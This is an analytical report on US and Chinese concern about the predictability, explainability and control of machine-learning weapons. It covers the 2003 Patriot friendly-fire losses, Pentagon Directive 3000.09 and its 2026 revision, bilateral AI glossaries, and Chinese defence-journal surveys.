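# US and Chinese concern about the transparency, explainability and predictability of machine-learning weapons

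## What transparency, explainability and predictability mean for a weapon built by machine learning

In machine learning, engineers show a program many examples and let it adjust its internal numbers until its outputs match the examples well enough, instead of writing out every rule themselves. A learned weapon system is a weapon, or a system that guides the use of one, whose behaviour comes partly from this training. Armed forces want such systems because nobody can write down rules for what a half-hidden tank looks like in every light. The drawback is that people cannot easily read the rules the system learns. Officers, officials and defence researchers in the United States and China have said, separately and in similar terms, that they do not want weapons whose behaviour they cannot foresee, explain or stop.

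People describe that worry in terms of transparency, explainability, predictability, reliability and controllability. These terms mean different things, as quickly becomes clear when they are applied to a particular weapon, but people often use them interchangeably.

### From the camera to the strike

A loitering munition is a small aircraft with a warhead that circles over an area, looks for a target and dives into it. Before launching a hypothetical one that hunts tanks, an operator enters a search area, a time limit and the kind of target. Ordinary code that any engineer can read handles these settings.

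The camera then delivers pictures, each of them a grid of numbers for brightness or heat. These go into a classifier, which here is a neural network: layers of small arithmetic units, each of which multiplies its inputs by adjustable weights, adds them up, applies a fixed function and passes the result on. The last layer gives one score for each class of object on the engineers' list. Suppose the list has three entries, "tank", "truck" and "neither", and one picture yields scores of 4.0, 2.0 and 0.5. A standard formula called softmax turns the scores into shares that add up to one:

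share for "tank" = e^4.0 / (e^4.0 + e^2.0 + e^0.5) ≈ 0.86

The engineers have also written a rule that the munition may attack only inside the search area, with no abort signal, and if the share for "tank" is above 0.90 in eight pictures out of ten. The share here is 0.86, so the munition keeps circling. If the tank score had been 4.6, the share would have been 0.92, and a few more pictures like it would have made the munition dive.

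The 4.0 and the 4.6 come from the network's weights, which were set by training and not chosen by a person. The network starts with more or less random weights and receives a picture that a person has already labelled. The training program computes an error L, commonly the negative logarithm of the share that the network gave to the right answer. It then shifts every weight w a little in the direction that shrinks the error: new w = old w − η × ∂L/∂w, where η is a small step size. The *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms* (2024), written by US experts for the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, describes this cycle as running possibly hundreds of thousands of times before performance is acceptable. The result is a long table of numbers, with no line labelled "tracks" or "gun barrel".

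The threshold, the search area, the clock and the abort command are written rules, but the score they apply to is learned. If the score is bad, even a careful rule will produce a bad decision. A score of 0.92 is the tank class's share of a total split among three classes, not a 92 per cent chance that the object is a tank. The model has to assign even a combine harvester to one of those three classes.

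Chinese scholars have set out a "chain of decision" that fits this munition fairly well. In *Interim Findings on Artificial Intelligence Terms* (2024), from Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS), the chain runs from target identification through target confirmation, operation authorization and decision confirmation to task termination, with a reset if the task starts over. The classifier identifies the target, and the operator authorizes the operation when she sets the area and the time limit. Designs differ most at decision confirmation, where the munition may send back a picture and wait for approval, or may simply check its own rules and dive. In the Chinese entries, the AI system both identifies the target and verifies that it is lawful. The US experts took their steps for the same entry mostly from joint targeting doctrine, in definitions that do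 not mention AI.

### Five properties that come apart

Reliability is how often a system does what its makers intend in stated conditions. Explainability is how far a person can get a true and usable reason for a particular output. A system can have either without the other. Suppose the munition finds 97 out of 100 tanks in desert trials and never attacks a truck. It is reliable in deserts, but if an officer asks why it gave one picture a score of 0.92, the only true answer may be a huge number of multiplications, which the officer can't use. If the network were replaced with the single rule "attack anything longer than six metres with a hot engine", every strike could be fully explained, but the munition would be unreliable because it would also attack buses.

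Predictability is how well people can say in advance what a system will do in given conditions. If the munition misses three tanks in a hundred and nobody can say which three, people can predict its average performance but not whether it will hit on its next flight. A gun that always drops its shells fifty metres short is very predictable but useless until somebody corrects the sight. Controllability is whether people can direct, limit, interrupt and shut down a system. A working abort link makes the munition controllable even if nobody understands how its classifier works. A simple land mine is predictable but not controllable, because nobody can call it off.

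Transparency has two senses. For users, it means how far they can inspect a system's design, data, tests and decisions. Even if a manufacturer gave its own army every weight and training image, the army might still be unable to explain a single output. Between states, transparency means how much of this information one side would let the other see, which is much more awkward.

Kapusta, Jin and colleagues (2025) write in *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* that modern models often behave as black boxes, that small changes in input can produce chaotic changes in output, and that testers cannot try every condition. The paper comes largely from the AI office of the Pentagon (the US defence department, also styled the Department of War since September 2025). It treats explainability as one way of controlling risk. Seeing the reason for an output can sometimes help a user avoid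 a mishap, and engineers have trouble diagnosing a failure without it.

How much predictability is enough is not a purely technical question. Conroy (2024), in *Spotlight Panel on Autonomous Weapons Systems*, argued at a Red Cross and Red Crescent conference that the standard is likely subjective and depends on military objectives. She also doubted that predictability is the right goal, because in her view some of the most shocking AI-enabled harm to civilians in current wars came from systems that did exactly what people asked of them. That is a good objection to treating predictability as a stand-in for lawful or humane use, but it doesn't address the narrower concern of commanders who want a weapon to do what they ordered.

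Conroy's example of high reliability within a narrow range of behaviour is the close-in weapon system, an automatic gun that defends a ship against incoming missiles. Such guns can work from radar tracks and written criteria, without being trained on data. An autonomous weapon system, meaning one that can select and attack targets without further human action once activated, may therefore use machine learning or not. *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (Garamone, 2023) quoted a US defence official who made the same point about future systems. A learned system does not have to be autonomous either. The munition's classifier could instead run on an analyst's computer and draw boxes around vehicles.

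### Frozen models and models that keep learning

All this assumes that the model's weights do not change. Engineers can freeze a model before use, so that the munition flies with exactly the weights they tested. They can also retrain it between missions and deploy a new version, or let it keep adjusting its weights in the field based on what its camera records. Kapusta and colleagues describe this last option as, functionally, "internal drift". After a week over different fronts, two munitions from the same crate would have different weights, and the test report would no longer accurately describe either of them.

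Freezing the model's weights removes that problem, but seasons, camouflage and enemy vehicles still change, so the conditions of use can come to differ from those of training. Engineers call this distribution shift. Kapusta and colleagues therefore want repeated checks after fielding, even if nobody has changed the model.

### Three kinds of system

The word "weapon" covers machines with rather different outputs, and evidence about one does not carry over automatically to another.

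In target recognition, the learned component produces a label and a position. Testers can compare both with the correct answers for each picture, so this is the easiest task to score.

Each movement an autonomous vehicle makes changes what its sensors detect next, so an early error can grow. The Chinese glossary defines swarm intelligence as many simple individuals accomplishing a complex task through simple cooperation, possibly without central control and with limited information about the whole. Understanding how one drone behaves is therefore not enough to understand how a swarm behaves. The National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* describes an order of 1 October 2026 to speed up the US Army's fielding of autonomous systems by fiscal year 2028. These systems include combat vehicles, supply boats, machines for breaching obstacles and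 "autonomous fires", which in army usage suggests artillery and missiles.

A language model is a network that has learned from a very large body of writing to continue a passage. A military headquarters might use one as a decision aid to summarise reports, rank targets or draft plans. The aid produces text and does not carry out attacks itself. A person acts on its output, and that person may be tired or short of time and may accept it without enough checking, a tendency called automation bias. Under the usual US definition, such an aid is not an autonomous weapon. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that the software kill chain, the sequence that leads from detection to attack, should be treated as a weapon system in its own right. On that view, some tools that now look like office software would fall under weapons policy.

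### What American and Chinese texts mean by the words

International forums have not agreed on a definition of lethal autonomous weapons, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026), which advises the US Congress. The closest thing to a dictionary between the United States and China is the pair of glossaries by Brookings and Tsinghua's centre, which came out of an unofficial dialogue in August 2024. The Brookings Institution's *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue* explains that the teams set their definitions side by side instead of looking for a minimal version both could accept. Neither glossary binds a government, but the Chinese working group included two retired senior colonels and two professors from the National University of Defense Technology, which belongs to the People's Liberation Army (PLA, China's armed forces, which answer to the Communist Party). The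 Chinese glossary is therefore a reasonable guide to how defence specialists in China use the words.

The two sides define autonomy similarly. Both reserve the word for systems that pursue goals in complex or unstructured surroundings with little or no human help, and both use "automation" or "automatic control" for something narrower. They differ on what counts as an autonomous weapon. The US experts use the definition in Directive 3000.09, the U.S. Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). Under this definition, a weapon is autonomous if, once activated, it can select and engage targets without further action by an operator, even if an operator supervises it and can override it. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* criticizes the routine use of the sub-categories "semi-autonomous", "operator-supervised" and "lethal autonomous"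 as if they were interchangeable.

The Chinese group starts from the People's Republic of China's *Working paper on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022), which divides such weapons into unacceptable and acceptable ones. An unacceptable weapon has at least five traits: it is lethal; no human intervenes at any point in the mission; nobody can stop it once it is active; it kills regardless of conditions and targets; and it "evolves", meaning it learns from its surroundings in ways that go beyond human predictions. An acceptable weapon may be highly autonomous but stays under human control throughout and can follow the laws of war.

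If the munition attacks without an operator's approval, it is an autonomous weapon system under the American definition, even when an operator is watching and can abort the attack. Under the Chinese scheme, the same weapon can be acceptable. Removing the abort link does not change the American label. Under the Chinese scheme, the weapon is now lethal, unsupervised and unstoppable, but it still distinguishes tanks from trucks and its weights are frozen, so on the natural reading it lacks two of the five traits that would make it unacceptable. It is hardly acceptable either, since nobody controls it, so it fits neither category. A proposal by seven European states, which Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 10, No. 6* contrasts with China's, would outlaw lethal systems that operate completely outside human control and a responsible chain of command, apparently without requiring the other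 traits.

The fifth trait makes prediction part of the Chinese definition of a forbidden weapon, and the American definition has no counterpart. The US glossary also has no entry for predictability, while the Chinese one requires that people be able to foresee outputs under different conditions and that results be repeatable. The US entry for "reliable" does use the Pentagon's principle of explicit, well-defined uses, with testing inside them, so the missing entry doesn't mean that Americans care less. The Chinese entry for reliability is broader and covers performance under various conditions, some resistance to attack, and a fallback for serious failures.

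The US and Chinese definitions of "human-machine interaction" also differ, though less obviously. The US experts define it as what operators do with unmanned systems to achieve a mission. The Chinese entry covers the whole civilian field of computer interfaces, including speech, gesture and emotion recognition. A US and a Chinese delegate could therefore agree to improve human-machine interaction and have quite different projects in mind.

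The Chinese term for "explainable", 可解释 (kě jiěshì), means nearly the same as the English. Both sides want reasons that a person can understand and that reflect how the system reached its output, rather than a plausible story made up afterwards. The Chinese definition adds that people should come to trust the result. "Trustworthy" is 可信赖 (kě xìnlài), or 可信 (kěxìn) for short. The American entry for this term relies mainly on the engineering idea of justified reliance on a service, and says that no method exists for measuring users' trust. The Chinese entry is closer to a statement of principles, including that AI should remain under human control.

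The two vocabularies differ most on control. The Chinese term 可控 (kěkòng), "controllable", covers human judgement from research through to use, the power to supervise, suspend or terminate the system, and final human responsibility. American usage divides these ideas among several terms. "Human judgment" concerns the use of force, and a commander could exercise it before launch and have no say afterwards. "Governability" includes the ability to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. "Controllability" is the ability to understand, regulate and manage an AI system's decisions.

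In Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025), the legal scholar Li Qiang finds no established Chinese definition of loss of control over AI. He proposes that it occurs when a system fails to operate as humans intended, or when humans cannot effectively oversee it and intervene. The American entry includes only the second condition. If the munition hits a farmer's truck while its operator still has a working abort button, that is a loss of control under Li's definition but an error under the American one.

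Translation adds slips of its own, as a comparison of the Chinese group's English text with the original, Tsinghua CISS's *人工智能术语研究阶段性成果* (2024), makes plain.

| Chinese | Plain sense | Wording in the English version |
|---|---|---|
| 可控 | controllable | "manageable" in one entry, "controllably" in another |
| 可信 | trustworthy | "credibly" |
| 无法终止性 | impossible to terminate | "irreversibility" |
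| 人类可随时中止其运行 | humans can halt its operation at any time | "allow human intervention at any time" |
| 有目的的人类控制 | purposeful human control | "meaningful human control" |

The fourth row matters most because a right to halt a weapon is a stronger commitment than a right to intervene, and an American who read only the English would miss the difference.

Under the Chinese group's definition of transparency, people should be able to understand how a system decides and what data it uses, as long as this does not harm national interests. The American definition has no such condition, but it concerns information for individuals who deal with the system. Neither definition provides for sharing information with a rival government.

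### Two views of where the concern leads

One view is that shared caution restrains both sides. Whatever the other side builds, commanders have selfish reasons to avoid a weapon that might strike the wrong target or start a fight nobody ordered. The dialogue gives this view some support. The Brookings Institution reports that both teams agreed on appropriate human oversight or control of AI-enabled weapons, although the participants were scholars and former officials who do not command forces.

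The other view is that rivalry overrides caution, because each side fears falling behind more than it fears its own machines. Its supporters can cite the presidential memorandum of June 2026, which required the Pentagon to revise Directive 3000.09 within 90 days and, as quoted by the Office of Senator Ruben Gallego, to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities* quotes a similar complaint from Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, that "the pace of war is changing faster than the process to support it".

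The two views differ on four questions. The first is how learned systems surprise their makers and whether better testing can prevent it. If the surprises persist, self-interest remains a reason for restraint; if engineers can easily remove them, much of the caution disappears too. The second is whether explanations make a weapon safer to use or mainly make people more willing to trust it. The third is whether the two governments' talks have changed anything either military does. The fourth is what Washington and Beijing could agree on that each could also check, since a munition with an abort link may look the same from outside as one without.

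## Why American officers and officials want weapons they can predict

The view that caution restrains both sides rests on self-interest, since an unpredictable weapon can hurt its owner before it hurts the enemy. American forces learned this in the 2003 Iraq war, when the US Army's ground-based Patriot air and missile defence system shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three aircrew.

Engineers wrote the rules that Patriot's computer used to distinguish missiles from aircraft, rather than having it learn them, so the case is not evidence about how neural networks fail. It does show what happens to a military when one of its own weapons behaves unexpectedly.

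### How Patriot shot down two friendly aircraft

Patriot fires only with an operator's authorization in semi-automatic mode, but in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. According to *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017), engineers adapted the automatic logic from Safeguard, a 1970s system meant to stop nuclear missiles at the edge of space. The air over a battlefield is far more cluttered than that. Hawley, a psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory with more than 35 years' experience with Patriot, had warned the Army in 1992 about relying on automatic mode.

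Early on 23 March 2003, a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado descending towards its base in Kuwait, having classified it as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) lists many causes. Engineers had programmed criteria broad enough to cover the many anti-radiation missiles available worldwide, and a descending Tornado met them. The battery sent an electronic identification query and got no answer, most likely because a power failure had disabled the aircraft's equipment without warning the crew. The battery's communications gear was still on its way from the United States, so the soldiers saw little of the wider air picture. They had about a minute to decide, and their training had taught them to react quickly and trust the system. If they had waited, the computer would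 probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed.

Commanders then told batteries to keep their launchers on standby. The computers could stay in automatic mode, but nothing would fire until somebody readied a launcher, which gave people a chance to check again. Two days after the loss of the Tornado, according to SpaceNews, a Patriot battery locked on to an American F-16. The F-16's pilot mistook the battery for an enemy one and fired on it.

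The following week a battery reported an incoming ballistic missile that did not exist; investigators later blamed electromagnetic interference. The officer in charge at battalion level ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." Hawley writes that the officer only wanted to prepare, and either did not know or forgot that the batteries below him were in automatic mode. The first launcher to become ready fired. The interceptor switched on its seeker to look for the missile and found a US Navy F/A-18 instead. The standby rule nominally gave people more control, but it also meant that, in automatic mode, an order to ready the launchers could make them fire.

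### Nine missiles among 41,000 flights

The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the secretary of defense, compared the roughly 41,000 sorties that coalition aircraft flew in thirty days with the nine enemy ballistic missiles that Patriot engaged in that time. The board rounded the ratio to 4,000 friendly flights for every enemy missile.

With a ratio like that, a very good classifier can still produce mostly false alarms. Let f be the chance that the system mistakes a friendly sortie for a missile, and suppose that it catches all nine real missiles. Then:

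share of alarms that are real = 9 / (9 + 41,000 × f)

| Chance of mistaking a friendly sortie | Expected false alarms | Real alarms | Share of alarms that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 410 | 9 | 98% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 41 | 9 | 82% |
| 1 in 4,556 | 9 | 9 | 50% |
| 1 in 20,500 | 2 | 9 | 18% |

If a system judges friendly aircraft correctly 99.9 per cent of the time, four out of five of its alarms would still be false. The last row roughly matches Hawley's count of eleven engagements, two of them against friendly aircraft. The match is loose, since the F/A-18 was shot down after a phantom track, not because the computer misread the aircraft itself. The system had to be even more accurate than this because some sixty batteries could each observe the same aircraft repeatedly. The board put the possible observations in the millions, and with two million observations, an error rate of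 one in a million produces two errors.

Error rates this low are also hard to prove. Testers would need almost 14,000 trial flights without a mistake, in conditions that resembled the war, to show with 95 per cent confidence that a system misidentifies fewer than one friendly flight in 4,556.

Theodore Postol, a physicist at MIT, argued in the Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a ‘Friendly Fire’ Failing* that with Iraq's air force grounded, there was no reason ever to fire at an airplane. He was right that an airplane was unlikely to be Iraqi, but a ban on shooting at aircraft would not have saved anyone, because the computer was reporting missiles and neither crew thought it was firing at an airplane.

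The British inquiry was able to identify the faulty rule, concluding that the criteria for classifying a target as a missile should have been much tighter and based on the missiles Iraq had. If a neural network had done the classifying, investigators would have found only weights, with no written criterion to tighten. They could have retrained it on more pictures of descending Tornados, but they would have found it harder to say what else it would misclassify as a missile.

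### What an unpredictable weapon costs its owner

After the second aircraft was lost, the US Air Force, which had operational control of the batteries, barred them from firing without specific permission, even in self-defence. Ballistic missiles often arrive too fast for crews to get permission, so Hawley judged that the order took Patriot "out of the fight". Iraq happened to fire no more of them. Similar restrictions were still in force when he wrote in 2017. Forces that cannot predict what a weapon will do may be afraid to switch it on, and so lose its protection. This is probably the strongest self-interested argument for predictability.

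Distrust can also keep a system from being fielded. Kapusta and colleagues observe that operators and commanders may be unable or reluctant to trust recommendations that nobody can explain. They also blame uncertainty about testing and assurance for the slow adoption of many AI tools, and they see assurance as a way to field AI faster.

Before 2003, the problem had been too much trust in the Patriot system. According to an Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), Patriot officers had spent twelve years training mainly against ballistic missiles, and some of the skills they needed to track aircraft had "atrophied". Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air defence centre, described the crews' job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". *Machine Failing* (2024) treats the Patriot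 losses as one of four cases in which flaws in acquisition and software development contributed to military accidents. Another is the 2017 collision of the destroyer USS John McCain, which killed ten sailors. The Navy at first blamed the crew, but later investigations found problems with the ship's navigation software.

Unpredictable weapons also make planning harder. The Tornado was flying the published return route. The British board noted that it might have flown another one if the planners had considered where the batteries were and how far their missiles could reach. To plan like that, people have to know how a weapon will behave. Feldman, Dant and Massey (2019), in *Integrating Artificial Intelligence into Weapon Systems*, describe how the US Navy plans for the use of Aegis, the combat system on many of its warships. A board of officers and senior enlisted sailors reviews each coming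 mission and prepares packages of automated behaviour, which the captain can then activate. A package is useful only if it behaves as the board that prepared it expected.

Machine learning makes a weapon's behavior harder to predict. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a weapon trained on many landscapes but validated only in temperate Europe. The weapon may perform worse in the tropics or East Asia, and tuning it further to pass the European tests can widen the gap.

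A weapon's predictability may also help the enemy. Feldman and colleagues make a version of this point when they warn that a force relying on one model has a single point of failure, which an adversary who obtains a copy can study. They recommend using several different models. But commanders who want to surprise the enemy still need to predict how their own weapons will behave, and each additional model needs its own tests before anyone on their side can do so.

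Officers are also personally accountable for what their weapons do. An Army board recommended a formal reprimand for the officer who had ordered the launchers to ready, because he had not aborted the missile in flight. Hawley thought this was unfair and clearly based on hindsight. An officer who knows the story still has good reason to ask what a system might do while he is responsible for it. Officers may face greater legal exposure with an opaque system. Wood and Rebera (2026), in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, argue that using one may be negligent if its unpredictability is likely to lead to dangers the user can foresee.

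Military lawyers face a related problem earlier, when they review a weapon. Pentagon policy requires them to check that each autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon, and each modification of one, is consistent with domestic and international law. They can only review the weapon that engineers describe and test, so if a munition's weights keep changing afterward, it is no longer the weapon they approved.

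Escalation is the reason that matters most between Washington and Beijing. Simmons-Edler and colleagues, who include a scholar at the US Army War College writing in a personal capacity, imagine an AI system on border patrol that mistakes warning shots for an attack and returns fire, or recommends it. The case is hypothetical, with no comparable record behind it. But the Tornado's crew were allies, and British and American investigators shared information openly after their deaths. If a battery made the same mistake with a Chinese patrol aircraft in peacetime, Beijing would have to decide very quickly whether it was a mistake.

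Wood and Rebera think that good human judgement can make up for much of this opacity. In one of their examples, a recognition system wrongly flags an unarmed person as a threat. A guard checks the video, sees no weapon and does nothing. That works as long as a person checks the output before the weapon fires, and Wood and Rebera accept that nobody may be able to stop an autonomous weapon beyond the range of its operator's link. Hawley is more pessimistic, even about crews with a working link. He writes that people are very poor at watching a machine for hours and then stepping in at the right second, and that an automated weapon with a badly trained crew is in effect fully automated. The Army changed its Patriot training after 2003, but similar errors still occurred in operational tests, especially when events did not follow the script.

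The Army kept Patriot despite all this. The Defense Science Board judged the system's missile defence in Iraq a substantial success, because the batteries engaged all nine missiles and clearly succeeded against at least eight. The board recommended giving operators more control. Hawley, too, accepts automatic fire against a mass of incoming missiles, where human operators could not keep up. Military self-interest is therefore a stronger reason to restrict an unpredictable weapon than to reject it altogether.

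### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The Pentagon issued its directive on autonomy in weapon systems in November 2012 and replaced it with a longer version in January 2023. In *NOTEWORTHY*, Scharre (2023), who had led the group that drafted the original, called the new version the first major update. The directive is mainly concerned with "unintended engagement", meaning the use of force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not intend to attack. The term also covers unacceptable collateral damage. Both Patriot losses fit this definition.

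The directive's best-known rule is that a weapon's design must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The glossary does not define "appropriate", and the rule does not require a person to approve each shot, so a commander may exercise that judgement entirely before launch. Testing must then give sufficient confidence that the weapon will stay within the area, time and other limits the commander intended. If the weapon cannot do so, it must end the engagement or get further input from an operator before continuing.

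The U.S. Department of Defense asks for realistic trials against an enemy who adapts, including analysis of "unanticipated emergent behavior". When engineers change a system after its first operational tests, testers have to check that its critical safety features still work. For weapons with AI, they must also confirm that engineers can quickly reprogram the algorithms on new data. Somebody then has to keep watching for changes in the design or the surroundings that call for new tests, which is the closest the department's directive comes to a rule about distribution shift.

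The requirements on understanding seem to address the kind of problem seen in the F/A-18 case. The interface must make clear to trained operators which actions they need to perform and which the system will perform itself. It must also show the system's status and give clear procedures for switching functions on and off. The services must train operators and commanders in what the weapon's autonomy can and cannot do under realistic conditions. Technologies and data sources must be "transparent to, auditable by, and explainable by relevant personnel", to a degree that suits the harm a failure could cause.

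An autonomous weapon also needs approval from three senior officials before formal development, and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews, joined by the under secretary for research in the first and the under secretary for acquisition in the second. If the algorithms, targets or operating environment later change substantially, the weapon has to go through both reviews again.

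All this aims at an acceptable risk and not at zero. The text points out that minimizing failures does not mean "never engaging targets".

### The 2020 principles and the revision of 2026

In February 2020 the secretary of defense adopted five ethical principles for AI, three of which are relevant to this subject. The 2023 directive repeats all five in full.

"Traceable" means that relevant personnel adequately understand the technology and can audit its methods, data sources and documentation. This gives users transparency about how developers built the system, but a program office could meet the standard without being able to explain any single output.

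The US glossary borrows the "Reliable" principle, which requires a system to have explicit, well-defined uses and to be tested within them. The full text adds that this testing must continue throughout the system's life, so one round of trials before fielding is not enough.

To be "governable", a system must have an off switch and be able to detect and avoid unintended consequences. The wording doesn't specify whether a distant operator must control the switch or whether an automatic cut-out on board would be enough. The difference would matter a great deal to a commander watching a munition head for the wrong vehicle.

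The principles were still part of the working rules in March 2025. Kapusta and colleagues' framework, which the Pentagon cleared for publication that month, includes applying them in its definition of AI assurance. The presidential memorandum that ordered the directive's revision within 90 days came out in early June 2026, according to Formosa Deportiva's *El Pentágono ve un papel más amplio para la IA*, so a new text was due in early September. In late July, Just Security was still arguing over how the Pentagon should update the existing definitions. It is uncertain whether a revised directive has followed, or whether it would keep the 2023 requirements.

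Official statements from that summer anticipate more autonomy but also call for human control. The Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine in April 2026 but did not publish it. According to a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, the doctrine anticipates "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring" and says that the speed of war and rivals' progress may require completely autonomous systems. It also warns forces against relying too heavily on AI output without human control, according to Mail.ru's *Bloomberg*, a Russian summary of the story. Asked about the change, a Pentagon official said that "a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions". Cameron Stanley, the department's chief AI officer, promised to keep human judgement at the centre of every targeting decision.

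The official's statement goes further than the directive, which has never required a human in the loop. It describes current practice, which can change without a change to the rules. Pressure to change that practice is growing. On 2 December, Vincent (2026) reported in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that an internal memo now sets near-term deadlines for a new Autonomous Warfare Command.

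### How much the directive restrains

Critics reply that the directive cannot restrain much because it prohibits no class of autonomous weapon. Breaking Defense (2023) reported that the revision added no major new limits on developing them. Experts it interviewed said the revision's main achievement was to turn a vague review into a procedure that officials could follow. Human Rights Watch (2023) called the text an inadequate response to the dangers and cited a 2019 finding by the Congressional Research Service that no weapon was known to have gone through the senior review. When campaigners asked in January 2023 whether any had done so since, a Pentagon official declined to discuss individual systems.

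That silence may mean that the services ignored the review, kept its results secret, or avoided proposing weapons that would need it. In the last case, the rule would have restrained them, though outsiders could not tell.

The directive exempts an autonomous weapon from senior review if it defends a base or a crewed vehicle against sudden or massed attack, an operator supervises it, and its targets are objects and not people. A Patriot battery firing automatically at incoming missiles appears to fall under this exemption, even though the Patriot's failures are among the best illustrations of the directive's purpose. It would still have to meet the rules on testing, interfaces and training.

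In cases of urgent military need, the deputy secretary of defense can waive the two senior reviews and the checks that go with them, so that a weapon can go ahead without three senior officials having to agree. The waiver does not cover the separate requirements for testing, legal review and human judgement. The Pentagon's director of operational testing still judges whether the weapons under that office's oversight have met the testing standards, and the under secretary for research still evaluates developmental testing.

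Hawley's experience weakens the case for the directive. By his account, air defence systems had worked for roughly twenty years under a similar demand for "positive human control". Nobody defined the demand clearly, and it had little effect on how people built or used the weapons. Developers and users would declare it met even if they had little more than "a warm body" at the console. Air Force commanders imposed the effective restraint in 2003, when they took away the batteries' authority to fire after two aircraft had been lost.

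## The same concern in Chinese military writing

Chinese officers and defence researchers have much the same worries as American officers, plus a few that are specific to China. American officers could study the Patriot losses from a war they fought themselves, but China has not fought a war in more than forty years and has no comparable record. Its officers and researchers reason mostly from the general behaviour of neural networks, from exercises, and from what they read about American forces.

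### What Chinese defence journals say

The fullest survey is *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (Bresnick 2024), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. Bresnick read 130 Chinese-language journal articles on military AI from 2020 to 2022 and concentrated on the 59 that discussed obstacles to building or fielding it. People affiliated with the PLA or its academies wrote 20 of the 59, engineers and researchers in the defence industry wrote 16, and academics at universities outside the PLA wrote 12. Of the other 11, eight gave no affiliation, two came from companies without clear defence links and one came from a government ministry. More than three quarters of the 59 appeared in journals run by the PLA, the defence industry or another part of the government.

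Bresnick groups the doubts about trustworthiness under six terms.

| Term | What the Chinese articles say |
|---|---|
| Explainability | Machine learning is a black box. This is one of the main bottlenecks for AI, lowers trust, and would be risky in nuclear command or early warning |
| Controllability | People may be unable to control AI fully, so military use needs restrictions |
| Reliability | Autonomous weapons have reliability problems, which could make war between great powers more likely |
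| Robustness and security | Adversarial samples, which are inputs designed to cause errors, can deceive neural networks |
| Predictability | Neural networks make weapons less predictable, which raises the risk of accidents |
| Bias | Bias is a significant concern, especially in image recognition |

These writers mostly fear practical consequences. Autonomous systems might hit civilians or friendly troops, and soldiers who do not trust a system might use it badly or leave it switched off. Kapusta and colleagues made the same point about American operators.

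Some of this similarity may come from Chinese researchers reading American research. Bresnick's full table has twenty entries, but its notes cite only eighteen articles. Five of the entries rest at least partly on a single 2020 article by Zeng Zilin about how the American military applies AI and the difficulties it has met. Experts in the two countries have voiced the concern separately, but not all of them discovered it independently.

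Because open criticism of the PLA can damage a career, Bresnick counted a recommendation to develop something as a sign that the author thought it was lacking. That is sensible, but it may overstate the writers' pessimism, since an engineer who calls for better test ranges may just want money to build them.

His search terms matter even more. He looked for articles whose titles or abstracts combined "artificial intelligence" or "machine learning" with other terms, and six of the seven pairs he lists in English involve deterrence, nuclear weapons or strategic stability. Such a search will find people who worry about nuclear war, so it is not surprising that most of the scholars he cites thought AI could encourage pre-emptive strikes and make escalation harder to control.

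By contrast, *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence* (Wang, Lathrop and colleagues, 2026) found little discussion of escalation, or of AI acting outside human control. This study for RAND, an American research organisation, reviewed more than a hundred articles published from January 2024 to July 2025 in 16 journals and newspapers related to the PLA. Most of the articles are about using AI to speed up attacks and move supplies, and writers on technical topics such as sonar data have little reason to discuss nuclear crises. Both findings can be right about their own samples, so neither should be taken as the opinion of the PLA. Doubts about data and machine error appear in both samples, so that finding is better supported.

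### Data, standards and tests

The Chinese articles trace much of the unreliability to a shortage of data. A network meant to recognise tanks under fire needs pictures of them to train on, and China has almost none of its own. Some of its military data comes from exercises, which lack the scale and intensity of combat. Scholars in Bresnick's sample warn that a system trained on this data may behave differently in a war, a problem known as distribution shift.

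Poor record-keeping makes the shortage worse. Two researchers at the Dalian Naval Academy complain in an article on naval gunnery that the military writes some of its data on paper and seldom digitises it. Copying by hand introduces mistakes, and nobody elsewhere can train a system on records that exist only on paper aboard a ship. Other authors say that the PLA keeps poor track of the data it has, so that neither its own units nor its suppliers know what exists.

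A real war would not entirely solve this. Some of the scholars doubt that anyone could label battle data credibly, given the confusion of combat and the enemy's deceptions. If a drone films a burning decoy and an analyst labels it "tank", the next round of training will make the network slightly more likely to attack decoys.

They propose remedies including simulated data, algorithms that can learn from small samples, and partnerships with commercial firms. Wang and colleagues found that researchers were still working on the shortage of data in 2024 and 2025, particularly for underwater sensing and complex air combat. Simulated data can add to a small dataset, but it covers only the kinds of unexpected events that the simulation's programmers thought to include.

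Bresnick's sample also includes the complaint that developers build combat systems in "scattered and chaotic conditions", without common standards for data, algorithms or testing. Two manufacturers could then each report that their classifier finds 97 of every 100 tanks, but the figures would not be comparable if one tested on clear days and the other in smoke.

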